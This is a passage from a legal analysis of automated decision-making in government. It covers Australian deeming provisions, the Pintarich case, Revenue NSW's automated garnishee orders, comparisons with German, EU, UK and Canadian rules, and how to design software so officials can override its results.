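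A deeming provision also does not settle what the Act means. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, registers business names with a program under a provision much like section 6A. It must reject a name that is "nearly identical" to a registered one, and the program tests this with 14 rules based on a ministerial determination. The NSW Ombudsman recounts that the program accepted "Central Coast Surf Academy" although "Central Coast Surf School" was already registered. The federal merits review tribunal upheld that result and several like it, sometimes with obvious reluctance, because it thought the coded rules were the only test. In three other cases, the tribunal set the registrations aside. It held, for example, that "Melbourne Child Psychology" was too close to "Melbourne Children's Psychology Clinic", because the ordinary meaning of "nearly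 identical" also mattered. The tribunal members disagreed about whether the program's decisions were right, even though nobody disputed that they were legally ASIC's.

Some deeming provisions also make a bad result hard to replace, and a few give the named official no power to replace it. Under section 495B of the Migration Act, the minister may substitute a decision only if the program "was not functioning correctly" and the new decision is more favourable to the person. A program that accurately applies badly chosen rules is arguably functioning correctly, so the minister might be unable to use this power when it is most needed.

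### Whether deeming supplies the weighing

Discretionary decisions pose a harder problem. Section 6A covers "any purpose" for which the Secretary may make decisions, and many of the Secretary's decisions are discretionary. An agency could argue that Parliament knew this and, by choosing broad words, allowed a program to exercise discretion as well. The agency could add that if the law treats the output as the Secretary's decision, it must also treat the Secretary as having done whatever a valid decision requires.

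The first half of this argument has some force, because Parliament can remove the need for personal consideration if it does so clearly. The second half is weaker, because the section establishes whose decision the output is but does not cover how it was reached. A human Secretary who refused every claim of a certain type without reading it would also have made a decision, but a court could set it aside for fettering the discretion. It would be odd if the same refusal became lawful because a program had issued it. The Attorney-General's Department takes the general position that administrative law applies in the same way whether a person or a system decides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman likewise found the automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments unlawful even though section 6A was in force.

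When the NSW Ombudsman examined the subject in 2021, no Australian court had ruled on the effect of a simple authorising clause. The 2019 federal guide had suggested that courts might read such clauses as allowing automated discretions in limited circumstances, such as when the outcome can only benefit the person. The NSW Ombudsman thought it "extremely unsafe" for an agency to rely on this, since Parliament could easily have said so if it had meant it. In March 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman still considered it unsettled whether officials must exercise every discretion personally. Until a court decides, an agency should assume that a deeming provision identifies the decision-maker but does not remove the need to weigh the relevant considerations.

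### Pintarich and the letter nobody meant to send

If no deeming provision applies, a computer's output may not be a decision. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) is the leading Australian case. Mr Pintarich owed a large tax debt and had asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest on it. In December 2014 the office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, described there as including an estimate of the interest. An official had typed details into a template but did not check the letter that the computer produced from it. Mr Pintarich paid, but the office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

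The Full Court of the Federal Court divided two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, in the majority, held that a decision generally requires a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had never concluded that the office should waive the interest. Mr Pintarich therefore had no decision to enforce, and the office could still consider his request.

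Justice Kerr dissented. He observed that automated systems already made decisions that once required human thought, and that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt. He was also concerned that, under the majority's rule, an agency could issue something that looked like a decision in every respect and later disown it by citing what an official had or had not thought.

The difference matters to anyone who receives such a letter. Suppose the licensing office's system mistakenly sends the applicant with the theft conviction a letter saying she has her licence, and she buys a car with dual controls. On the majority's view, she has no licence because no official decided to give her one, and she could not have known this from the letter. On Justice Kerr's view, she has a licence until somebody lawfully takes it away, and the public bears the risk of the office's mistake.

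If the system mistakenly refuses her, the majority's view helps her because her application is still undecided and the office must deal with it. But some rights to go to court depend on there being a "decision", and the NSW Ombudsman reports a concern that people could lose those rights if a machine completely replaces the official. An ombudsman could still investigate, since ombudsmen look at an agency's conduct as well as its decisions.

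The majority's rule fits the older cases on dictation and fettering, in which courts also examined whether an official really decided. Justice Kerr's concern is persuasive too, because the recipient of a letter cannot see how the agency produced it. A court could respect both by treating the letter as a decision that its recipient may rely on or challenge, with the lack of any thought behind it as a ground for setting it aside. The majority did not hold this, and later in 2018 the High Court refused permission to appeal. A deeming provision avoids some of the difficulty, but only for the programs it covers, and a court might still have to decide whether a faulty template letter was a decision that a program had "made".

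In 2020 two barristers, James Emmett SC and Myles Pulsford, relied on the reasoning in *Pintarich* when they advised the NSW Ombudsman on a much larger system at Revenue NSW.

### Revenue NSW and the traffic lights

A garnishee order requires someone who owes money to a debtor to pay it to the creditor instead. A bank owes its customers the money in their accounts, so an order to the bank can empty an account. Only courts used to make these orders. The Fines Act 1996 gave the power to an official now called the Commissioner of Fines Administration, who heads Revenue NSW. People receive several notices about an unpaid fine, but no specific warning before an order.

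The agency made 6,905 garnishee orders in the 2010–11 financial year. After it began sending them to banks electronically, and then automated the process, the number rose to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021). Each night the system sent the major banks a file naming thousands of people. Some learned that their money had been taken only when they could not pay at a supermarket checkout. They complained to the Ombudsman, but at first neither they nor the Ombudsman knew that a program had issued the orders.

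The agency made the system less harsh in stages. From August 2016 it told banks to leave a minimum amount in each account, at first $447.70. In September 2018 it added a machine learning model to identify and exclude vulnerable people. These changes reduced the hardship, and complaints fell, but neither change addressed who was making the decision.

Under section 73 of the Fines Act, the Commissioner "may" make an order, but only if "satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement action against the person. Another section provides that enforcement action "is to be taken" once certain earlier steps have failed. The Commissioner can delegate the power to public servants, but the Act has no provision deeming a computer's decisions to be the Commissioner's. From January 2016 to March 2019, the system issued orders without a delegate being satisfied that the Act authorised enforcement action.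 Emmett and Pulsford concluded that this was unlawful because nobody had formed the opinion on which the power depended, and nobody who held the power had exercised it.

In December 2018 the Ombudsman suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice. The agency did not, and in March 2019 it added an official to the process, believing this would remove any legal doubt. Each day a delegate received one report on everyone the system had selected, often thousands of people. The report showed a traffic light for each of the system's rules, such as that everyone on the list was between 18 and 70 and that none of them had died. If all the lights were green, the delegate approved the whole batch.

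The lights were almost always green, because the system had already applied the same rules when it chose the names. A red light could reveal a coding error or an inconsistency, so the check had some value as quality control, but it gave the delegate little reason to think about whether to make the orders.

Emmett and Pulsford accepted that the new step solved one problem, since a person with the power now approved the orders, and that a delegate could consider many people at once. But they could not tell from the process whether the delegate had become "satisfied" as the Act required. For example, one light referred to a period of 21 days, and it was unclear whether this was the Act's waiting period or whether delegates knew what it meant. The Act also allowed the agency to seize property or register a charge on land, and nothing showed that anyone had chosen between these and an order to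 the bank. The barristers thought a delegate could not lawfully exercise a discretion by approving orders just because the lights were green.

Revenue NSW changed the report in May 2021 and again in early 2022. The delegate now had to tick a box to confirm that they had read and understood the report and were satisfied that the Act authorised enforcement. The report also explained each light in words and noted that the delegate did not have to issue the orders. In May 2023 Emmett, advising with Erin O'Connor Jardine, still thought the process did not comply with the Act. Three months later the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton SC, and Zelie Heger advised Revenue NSW that the version in use since May 2022 did comply.

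Both sides agreed that rubber-stamping would be unlawful. They disagreed mainly about how much the Act required of the delegate. Emmett thought she had to choose between the three kinds of enforcement, and perhaps also consider taking none. He thought she could leave the individual files unread only if she had considered what they might contain and reasonably concluded that it would not change her mind. The Solicitor General thought the Act required very little more of her than to be satisfied that enforcement was authorised and to consider any pending application for relief, such as a request for more time to pay. A well-explained report could support that limited conclusion for a large group.

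The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) adopted the Solicitor General's opinion, partly because an agency can reasonably rely on its own state's Solicitor General and partly because that opinion responded to Emmett's. It then judged each version of the system separately.

| Period | The official's part in fines orders | Finding by the NSW Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | None when the system issued the order | Contrary to law |
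| March 2019 to March 2022 | Approved batches on the basis of the lights | "Wrong", because the system gave delegates no clear and complete basis for deciding and kept poor records; lawfulness undecided |
| From March 2022 | Also confirmed the statutory condition, with an explanation of each light | No adverse finding |

The middle finding depended on evidence. Revenue NSW insisted that its delegates were trained and had actually thought about the orders, and the NSW Ombudsman had no testimony to the contrary. A form, whether good or poor, does not prove whether the person who signed it thought about the order. The Solicitor General recognised that someone might tick the box without reading the report, but anyone who challenged an order would have to prove that this had happened, which would be difficult for a debtor who had never met the delegate.

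The volume of orders is also still a weak point in the case for the current system. The Solicitor General relied partly on the large number of decisions to conclude that Parliament could not have expected a detailed assessment of each person. The NSW Ombudsman pointed out that this reasoning would be circular if the numbers were large only because of the technology, and that the technology did not exist in that form when Parliament passed the Act in 1996. The Solicitor General also conceded that a court might find it artificial to say that one person had directed a mental process to thousands of people at once. No court has yet considered the system, and few debtors have reason to bring a case, because they would still owe the fine if they won.

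Other agencies should therefore be slow to copy the tick box. It passed because the Fines Act, as the Solicitor General read it, left the delegate very little to decide. A licensing delegate has to judge whether each applicant is fit and proper, and could hardly do that for two thousand people by looking at a row of green lights. Revenue NSW had also used the system for other debts to the state, under a different Act that gave the delegate more discretion. The NSW Ombudsman expressed serious doubts about those batch approvals, and the agency has gone back to making the orders manually.

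The Ombudsman recommended that Revenue NSW identify anything a debtor had written or said about their case, so that the delegate would consider it before making an order. The NSW Government announced that the agency would carry out all the recommendations. The Ombudsman did not formally criticise Revenue NSW for failing to take legal advice in 2016, when there was little state guidance, but warned that the same failure today could itself amount to maladministration.

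### Drafting the authority

Under the drafting guidance that OPC updated in March 2026, a federal agency first works out how computers will be used in the decisions its Bill creates. If it needs a provision authorising that use, it must consult the Attorney-General's Department before it asks OPC to draft anything. It should also seek the department's advice if a program may exercise a discretion or make an evaluative judgement. Artificial intelligence raises further questions about ethical principles and mandatory guardrails.

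The provision must set out which decisions or actions a program may take. It must also name the responsible natural person by position or title, normally the minister or the head of the agency. OPC adds that the responsible person can be the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity, as ASIC is. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement for a natural person. Naming an office-holder is better if the aim is for someone to feel responsible.

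Senate committees then examine the Bill. They check whether the program could make discretionary or evaluative decisions, whether it could fetter a discretion, and whether the agency consulted the Attorney-General's Department. This is the only stage when people outside the government can object before the program affects anyone. But the committees see only the Bill, and a short clause modelled on section 6A contains almost no detail about the program.

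The Attorney-General's Department points to the Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024 as an example of a more complete set of safeguards. The Act set up a register of the names, such as a bank's, that can appear in place of a phone number at the top of a text message. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the communications regulator, runs the register. If ACMA uses automated decision-making, section 484K(5) requires its chair to publish on its website that an arrangement for automation exists and which provisions of the law it covers.

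The licensing Act could combine a publication clause of this kind with the other elements of the guidance:

| Clause | What it settles | Possible terms for the licensing office |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which decisions the program may make | It may refuse an applicant whose driver licence is suspended, but may not decide who is fit and proper |
| Arrangement | Who puts the program into use | The Commissioner, in writing, and she keeps control of it |
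| Responsibility | Whose decision the output becomes | The Commissioner's |
| Substitution | When an official may replace the output | Whenever she is satisfied that it is wrong, even if the program worked as designed |
| Review | Whether the applicant can seek merits review | Yes, of the program's decision and of any substitute |
| Publication | What the public can find out | The office's website lists each provision under which a program decides |

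The clauses on substitution and review need particular care. OPC asks agencies to consider whether a substituted decision is open to merits review, and how the power to substitute fits with any duty to review a decision personally. If the drafters overlook these questions, an applicant could lose her right of review because an official tried to correct the program's mistake.

The publication clause does not require ACMA to explain how its program works, but even a limited duty like this would have been useful in section 6A, which has none. People who read the 2021 Bill that changed "must" to "may" for job seekers could then have looked up section 42AF(2), found that a program was making decisions under it, and asked how the program would exercise the new discretion.

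## Legal limits on automating discretionary decisions

Section 6A determines whose decision a program's output is, but not whether the program may exercise a discretion. A legislature can settle the second question for every agency with a general rule. Germany bars full automation of decisions that involve discretion. The EU and the UK permit some automated decisions with safeguards, while Canada requires more human involvement as the likely harm increases. Australia still has no general rule, although in August 2026 it enacted broad powers to automate decisions in its disability insurance scheme.

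Suppose a social security Act provides that an agency "may" pay a hardship grant of up to $1,500 to someone on a low income who faces an essential expense. A father applies for money to replace his washing machine. He received a grant last year, but he explains that his daughter is ill and he has to wash her bedding every day. The agency's program gives his application a low score because of last year's grant. The agency could refuse him automatically based on the score, or it could show the score to an official and let her decide.

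### Germany's bar

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has been in force since 2017. It lets an agency fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", which is room for the agency to make a judgment that courts will largely respect. The word "may" in the hardship grant gives the agency discretion, so section 35a would rule out full automation even if another law said that a program could make the decision.

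An agency can apply a bar on automating discretionary decisions before it spends any money on software. It only needs to read the Act to see whether the decision involves discretion, and does not have to predict whether busy officials will check a program's results. The bar also avoids the awkward question of whether a program can weigh considerations at all.

However, section 35a covers less than it seems to. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, notes that German law recognises room for judgement about a statute's conditions only in specific cases. Courts treat most vague terms as having one correct application, which they can review in full. "Essential expense" would probably be such a term. The analyst who marked up the Act would call it an evaluative judgement and assign it to a person, but section 35a would not require this. If the Act said that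 the agency "must" pay anyone with an essential expense, a program could lawfully make the whole decision, provided a law permitted it.

According to Covilla, German scholars also think the bar is too broad because it rules out automation wherever there is discretion, even if a program would help to analyse complicated facts during the investigation. This objection is weaker if an official makes the final decision, because section 35a applies only to fully automated decisions. The agency could still use a program to check the father's income or summarise his file.

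The German parliament can also make exceptions to its own rule, and social benefits already have a separate rule. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider any important facts that the applicant has provided but the automated process would miss. A real German hardship grant would fall under this provision. The father's account of his daughter's illness looks like the kind of fact that should bring in an official, but a person or the software must first notice it.

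Estonia, by contrast, considered a draft amendment that would have let agencies use rule-based systems for discretionary decisions, with internal guidelines listing the alternatives available to the program. It shelved the draft for political reasons. Under such a law, the guidelines would function much like a policy, and an applicant whose situation was not listed would still need a person to hear the case.

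### Permission with safeguards in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) points out that refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Article 22 does not distinguish between discretionary decisions and those that follow a fixed rule, so it applies both to a hardship grant and to a pension that depends only on age.

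An early French version of the rule, from 1978, prohibited courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. The modern rule covers far more decisions but depends less on whether they require judgement.

European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people even if they never invoke it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person gives explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it. A public agency will usually need legal authorisation, since someone who urgently needs a grant is in a poor position to refuse consent. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards for the people affected, but each country's legislature can still decide to automate discretionary decisions.

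The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has now replaced it with four articles, in force since 5 February 2026:

- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement.
- **Article 22B** restricts such decisions if they rely on special category data, which includes information about health and ethnicity.
- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for significant automated decisions, including information about the decision and a chance to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
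- **Article 22D** allows ministers to make regulations on matters such as what counts as meaningful human involvement.

Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, reports that the regulator described this change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had told Parliament that the change would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where special category data was involved.

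Under the exception for special category data, Article 22B restricts the decision on the father's application if the program uses information about his daughter's illness, because the decision then rests partly on health data. The restriction may not apply if the program uses only his income and last year's grant. The agency could therefore face lighter data protection rules for the program that makes the worse decision, although a court might find that the agency had ignored a relevant consideration.

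Even if data protection law permits an agency to automate a decision, the agency still needs a legal power to do so. For many British benefits, that power comes from section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Like section 6A in Australia, section 2 does not expressly allow the computer to exercise discretion.

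Allowing automation with safeguards gives most people a quick answer and lets officials spend their time on those who object. This works well for people who receive the grant and do not need an official. But others may fail to object because they are ill, do not understand the notice or assume the computer must be right, and a right to ask for a human helps them little. A bar on automation would protect them without requiring them to do anything.

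### When a person's involvement counts

Under EU and UK rules, an agency must know whether a decision is "solely" automated. The EU authorities' 2017 guidelines require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has a similar test based on authority, understanding and the power to override.

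The person must also be involved before the agency decides. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, distinguishes human involvement in making a decision from human intervention, a safeguard that follows an automated decision. If an official reads the father's letter only after the program has refused him, the refusal was still solely automated.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related case, in which a lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 of the GDPR by attributing the decision to the lender, and the lender might not have been able to explain a score it had not calculated.

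The ruling matters to public agencies that buy scores from contractors. If officials nearly always refuse hardship grants to people with low scores, the contractor may already be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though an official signs each refusal. It is less clear how the ruling applies when an agency produces the score itself, because the court was concerned about two organisations dividing the work so that neither answered for the result. It is also unclear how the ruling applies when an official usually follows the score but looks for exceptions, because the German court had found that a poor SCHUFA score led to refusal almost every time.

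In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. It worked on the case with the French regulator, CNIL, which had received a complaint from a human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud and low customer ratings, and drivers could not earn money through the platform while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

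Uber disputes this and has said it will appeal. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The fine shows that regulators will treat the loss of someone's livelihood as serious. But because the authority found no human involvement, its decision gives little guidance to an agency whose officials spend two minutes on each file.

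### The gap for assisted decisions

Once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, Articles 22 and 22A to 22D generally stop applying, however much the program influenced the outcome. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) identifies this gap in the UK's new safeguards. The father is entitled to the protections in Article 22C if the program alone refuses his grant, but not if an official considers the same score for a few minutes and agrees with it. In that case, he may still be able to appeal or seek judicial review, and the official must still obey the ordinary rules of administrative law.

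This gives agencies an incentive to avoid the safeguards by adding an official whose involvement is just enough to count, even if she knows little about how the program works. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* pointed out that human involvement did not guarantee a fair decision under the UK's old rule either. Huq argues that part of the answer is the official's common law duty to make reasonable inquiries, including about the system's reliability.

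The EU's AI Act fills some of the gap because it covers systems that assist officials as well as those that decide. AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits is classed as high-risk. Article 14 requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

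These duties concern the quality of oversight and do not reserve discretion for officials. Covilla notes that the Act neither prohibits nor specifically regulates automated discretionary decisions. The Act's definition of AI also excludes simple programs whose rules were written entirely by people. A program that refused every applicant who had received a grant in the past year would probably fall outside the Act, although it could fetter discretion more completely than a sophisticated model.

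The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions. An agency should check the consolidated text for the date that now applies to its system. Before that date, it can adopt the same arrangements voluntarily.

### Canada's tiers by impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019, bases the official's role on the effects of the decision. It applies to systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, so an agency cannot avoid the directive by putting an official at the end of the process.

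Before using a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. The answers place the system at one of four levels. Level I covers slight, brief and reversible effects, and level II covers moderate effects that are probably short-term and reversible. At both levels, the system may make the final decision. Level III covers serious, lasting effects that are hard to reverse, and level IV covers very serious, irreversible effects. At these levels, humans must take part at specified points in the process and make the final decision.

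This approach directs officials' time to the decisions that could do the most harm, and it accounts for recommendations, which can be nearly as influential as automated decisions. But the level does not depend on whether the Act creates a discretion. A department might put the hardship grant at level II because the amount is small and the father can apply again. The program could then refuse him without an official considering why he needs a second grant. Conversely, a decision to end someone's long-term payment under a fixed rule might reach level III and require an official, who could catch a mistake in the facts but would have no discretion to exercise.

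The directive is government policy, so it cannot authorise a program to exercise a power that a statute gives to an official. Canadian courts also apply the rule against fettering. So a department that looked only at the impact level could comply with the directive and still make an unlawful decision. It needs to consider both how much harm the decision could do and who has the power to make it.

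The hardship grant would fare as follows under each set of rules, taking section 35a as the German example:

| Rules | The program refuses the grant | An official decides after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Not allowed, because the agency has a discretion | Allowed; section 35a does not apply |
| EU, Article 22 | Allowed if a law authorises it and provides safeguards | Outside Article 22 if she really decides; uncertain if she relies heavily on the score |
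| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Allowed with safeguards, but restricted if the program uses the daughter's health data | Outside the safeguards if her involvement is meaningful |
| Canada's directive | Allowed at levels I and II, if the statute also permits it | Allowed at every level, with the directive's other requirements |

### Whether some discretion is safe to automate

A complete bar on automating discretionary decisions could prevent uses of AI that would do little harm. Covilla argues that officials sometimes exercise discretion by recognising patterns, which machine learning can also do. The main example is a local health authority that cannot inspect every fruit seller at once, so an official chooses where to go. She may rely on previous hygiene problems or just remember walking past a particular shop. The choice is discretionary because the law does not prescribe it, but it requires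 no detailed understanding of the shopkeeper's life. An algorithm trained on inspection records could make it.

Critics reply that machine learning relies on correlations, whereas officials reason about causes. Covilla responds that officials do not always reason about causes either, and that a correlation can be enough for some choices. An explanation of the correlations could also serve as the reasons for a decision that does not affect anyone's rights. As for fettering discretion, administrators may sometimes bind themselves with internal criteria, and a system that updates its model can change its answers as it receives new data.

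Covilla accepts substantial limits on this argument. The program could choose which shop to inspect, but it should not impose a penalty, because that might harm the shopkeeper's rights. It should not make policy choices either. In public purchasing, for example, it could help officials draft the criteria for comparing bids, but officials should decide what to buy and how much to spend. Humans should decide any challenge to an automated decision.

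With these limits, the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Refusing the hardship grant could harm the father, so Covilla's own test seems to rule out automating that decision, although the article also mentions allocating social benefits as a possible use of AI. The case for automation is much stronger for inspections. But a program trained on past inspections may keep sending inspectors to the same shops because those have recorded problems. The authority could reduce this risk by inspecting some shops at random.

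The argument from correlation applies poorly to individual benefits. A correlation describes what usually happened in similar cases, but the father is asking for an exception because his case is different. If few previous applicants had a child who needed clean bedding every day, the program may have no useful pattern to follow. Updating the model might help next year's applicants, but it does not give this father a hearing. Lord Justice Bankes's requirement that a public body be willing to hear the exceptional case protects people in this position.

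Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher argue in a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026) that discretionary decisions are more dangerous to automate because they have no single right answer for a program to calculate. They accept that humans do not always make better decisions than machines.

Treating like cases alike is a fair argument for automation, but a clear policy can also make officials more consistent, and it keeps the person who can recognise that two cases are different. A program could still help by identifying applicants who almost certainly qualify, so that an official can approve them quickly and spend more time on the father's application.

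### Australia's unfinished choice

In July 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt recommended that the Australian government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. The department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (August 2025) summarises 41 public submissions, 20 survey responses, eight roundtables and three smaller discussions.

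Half of the survey's 20 respondents wanted stricter rules for automated systems than for people, 40 per cent wanted the same rules, and none wanted looser ones. The sample is far too small to measure public opinion, but the submissions and meetings also produced broad themes of transparency, risk assessment, opportunities for human intervention, and rights of review. The summary does not say whether agencies should be able to automate discretion, a question that Germany's law settles directly. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies.

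Parliament changed the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability, without waiting for the framework. A Bill introduced in May 2026 allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", which included exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. In their submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) said they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised programs to make discretionary decisions.

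The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the purpose more narrowly, giving the examples of processing claims and payments. Santow and Sacher had no great objection to automating such simple, non-discretionary decisions, but warned that the Bill could allow a program to decide a person's support needs and access to the scheme. The Bill would also replace ordinary internal review of automated decisions with a power for the head of the agency to intervene.

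The government's July amendments required the agency head to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This would give people notice of a program but would not stop it from being used for discretionary decisions. The department's summary of the August amendments lists no further change to the automation provisions. The Federal Register of Legislation shows the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) in force as Act No. 66 of 2026, dated 20 August.

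Express words of this kind weaken the NSW Ombudsman's objection to relying on general authorising clauses, but they do not show how a program can exercise a discretion properly. For example, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) says that the agency must consider whether refusing a support could harm family relationships or informal support networks. A program with no information about a participant's family cannot consider this, so a court might find its decision unlawful even though Parliament had authorised the agency to use the program.

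Brennan and colleagues proposed a general rule against automating discretion, with an exception where its exercise is for the person's "clear and unambiguous benefit". Under this rule, the program could approve the father's hardship grant but not refuse it. The exception makes sense for simple approvals, since few people want to wait for an official to confirm them. It is harder to apply if the program awards the father $400 when he needs $1,500, because the partial award is also a partial refusal. The safest version would let the program pay the full amount requested and require it to send every other case to an official.

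On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill with a similar general rule. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's parliamentary record, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions. It would also require risk assessments and a way for a human to override high-risk decisions, so it roughly combines Germany's bar with Canada's tiers. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes Chaney's argument that automation can process routine, rules-based decisions faster and more consistently than a person alone, leaving staff more time for complex cases.

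The bill follows Chaney's March 2026 policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, which uses "automated decision-making" for any decision that a program makes or materially influences. If the bill keeps that scope, it would cover decisions by officials who rely on a score as well as decisions a program makes alone, and would avoid the gap in the European rules. The general bar would prevent the program from refusing the father a hardship grant, and the safeguards could still apply if the program advised an official to refuse him.

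Kate Chaney's statement on introducing her bill, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), presents the bill as a single standard for the whole of government. Whether it would be one depends partly on its exceptions. The new NDIS law expressly permits what the bill would generally prohibit, and that permission would remain if the bill exempted automation authorised by another Act. The bill's prospects depend on the government, which is still developing its own framework. For now, an Australian agency has to work out the limits on automating a discretion from the Act it administers and from administrative law.

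## Designing a tool the official can overrule

An agency that leaves a decision to an official also has to give her software that lets her make it. If the Act allows three outcomes and her screen offers one, she will usually choose that one, even if her training manual tells her to consider each case on its merits. In Australia's home care program for older people, assessors have been unable since November 2025 to change the funding level that an algorithm produces, even when they think it is clinically wrong. Both the law and the software restrict them, so changing the software alone would not help.

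### How a screen can bind an official

Software can hinder the licensing delegate in at least five ways as she decides about the applicant with the old theft conviction, and its designers may not have intended any of them.

| Fault | What the delegate sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No field for unlisted circumstances | Boxes for the offence and its date, but nowhere to record the applicant's conduct since | An open field whose contents appear on the decision screen and take the case off any automatic path |
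| A result nobody can change | "Refuse" in grey type above a single "Confirm" button | A control that replaces the result with any outcome the Act allows |
| One finding triggers the outcome | She records the conviction and the system sends the refusal letter | A separate decision screen with no outcome selected in advance |
| Extra work only for those who disagree | One click to accept, but a form to complete before she can reject | The same demands whichever way she decides |
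| Time targets that leave no room to look | A countdown, or a daily tally beside her colleagues' totals | Targets based on how long it takes to read a whole file, with difficult cases counted separately |

A rules-based program only has to detect that the applicant has written something in an open field and send the case to a person. It cannot score a paragraph about somebody's life, which gives designers a reason to avoid open fields, but it does not need to. An open field is useless if what the applicant writes never reaches anyone who can act on it.

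An override can be too narrow. If a delegate deciding a licence application can change "refuse" to "grant" but cannot add a condition, the software has removed a lawful outcome. She may refuse an applicant she would have licensed to work under supervision. Putting the decision on a separate screen avoids the fault in a job-seeker system that cancelled payments as soon as an official recorded a failure.

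Managers may worry that counting difficult files separately will lead staff to label every file difficult. They can check a sample of those files. That seems better than a target that penalises the delegate each time she reads an applicant's letter.

These faults do not make every decision unlawful. A delegate who considers the case properly and then persuades the IT desk to issue the right licence has exercised her discretion, but few people will go to the IT desk several times a week. Before launch, the agency could take a case in which the Act plainly permits an unusual outcome and ask an ordinary member of staff to produce it on the system. The tool is not ready if she needs a programmer's help to do this.

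### Four kinds of override

Agencies often describe a system as having "human override" without specifying what the official must do to use it.

| Kind of override | How it works | Where it fits best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | The official changes the result and moves on | Small decisions that are easy to correct | Inconsistency or favouritism, with no record of why |
| With written reasons | She changes the result and explains the change | Most discretionary decisions about individuals | The explanation deters her if agreement needs none |
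| With a second approval | Another official must agree before the change takes effect | Large payments, or a real danger of fraud | The second official becomes the true decision-maker |
| By referral in exceptional cases | She cannot change the result but can send the case to someone who can | High-volume decisions in which the Act gives her little or no choice | Nobody notices the exception, or the threshold excludes it |

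Requiring a second person to approve a departure from the tool's recommendation can create a legal problem. Suppose the licensing delegate wants to depart from a recommendation to refuse, but office procedure requires her team leader's consent, and he says no without having read the file. If the delegate then signs a refusal she disagrees with, she is in much the same position as the housing minister in *Lavender*, who let a colleague decide. The office could avoid this by giving the power to decide these cases to the team leader, who would then have to read the file, or by letting him comment but leaving the final decision to the delegate.

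Referral has a similar weakness where the front-line official holds the discretion. If she can only refer unusual cases to someone more senior, nobody exercises the discretion in the cases she keeps. Referral is easier to defend when the statute prescribes a result and allows a more senior person to depart from it.

Written reasons are probably the best choice for the licensing office. They let the delegate decide, and the office can use them to see where the recommendations go wrong. They work less well if the software requires them only when she disagrees.

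### When only disagreement needs a reason

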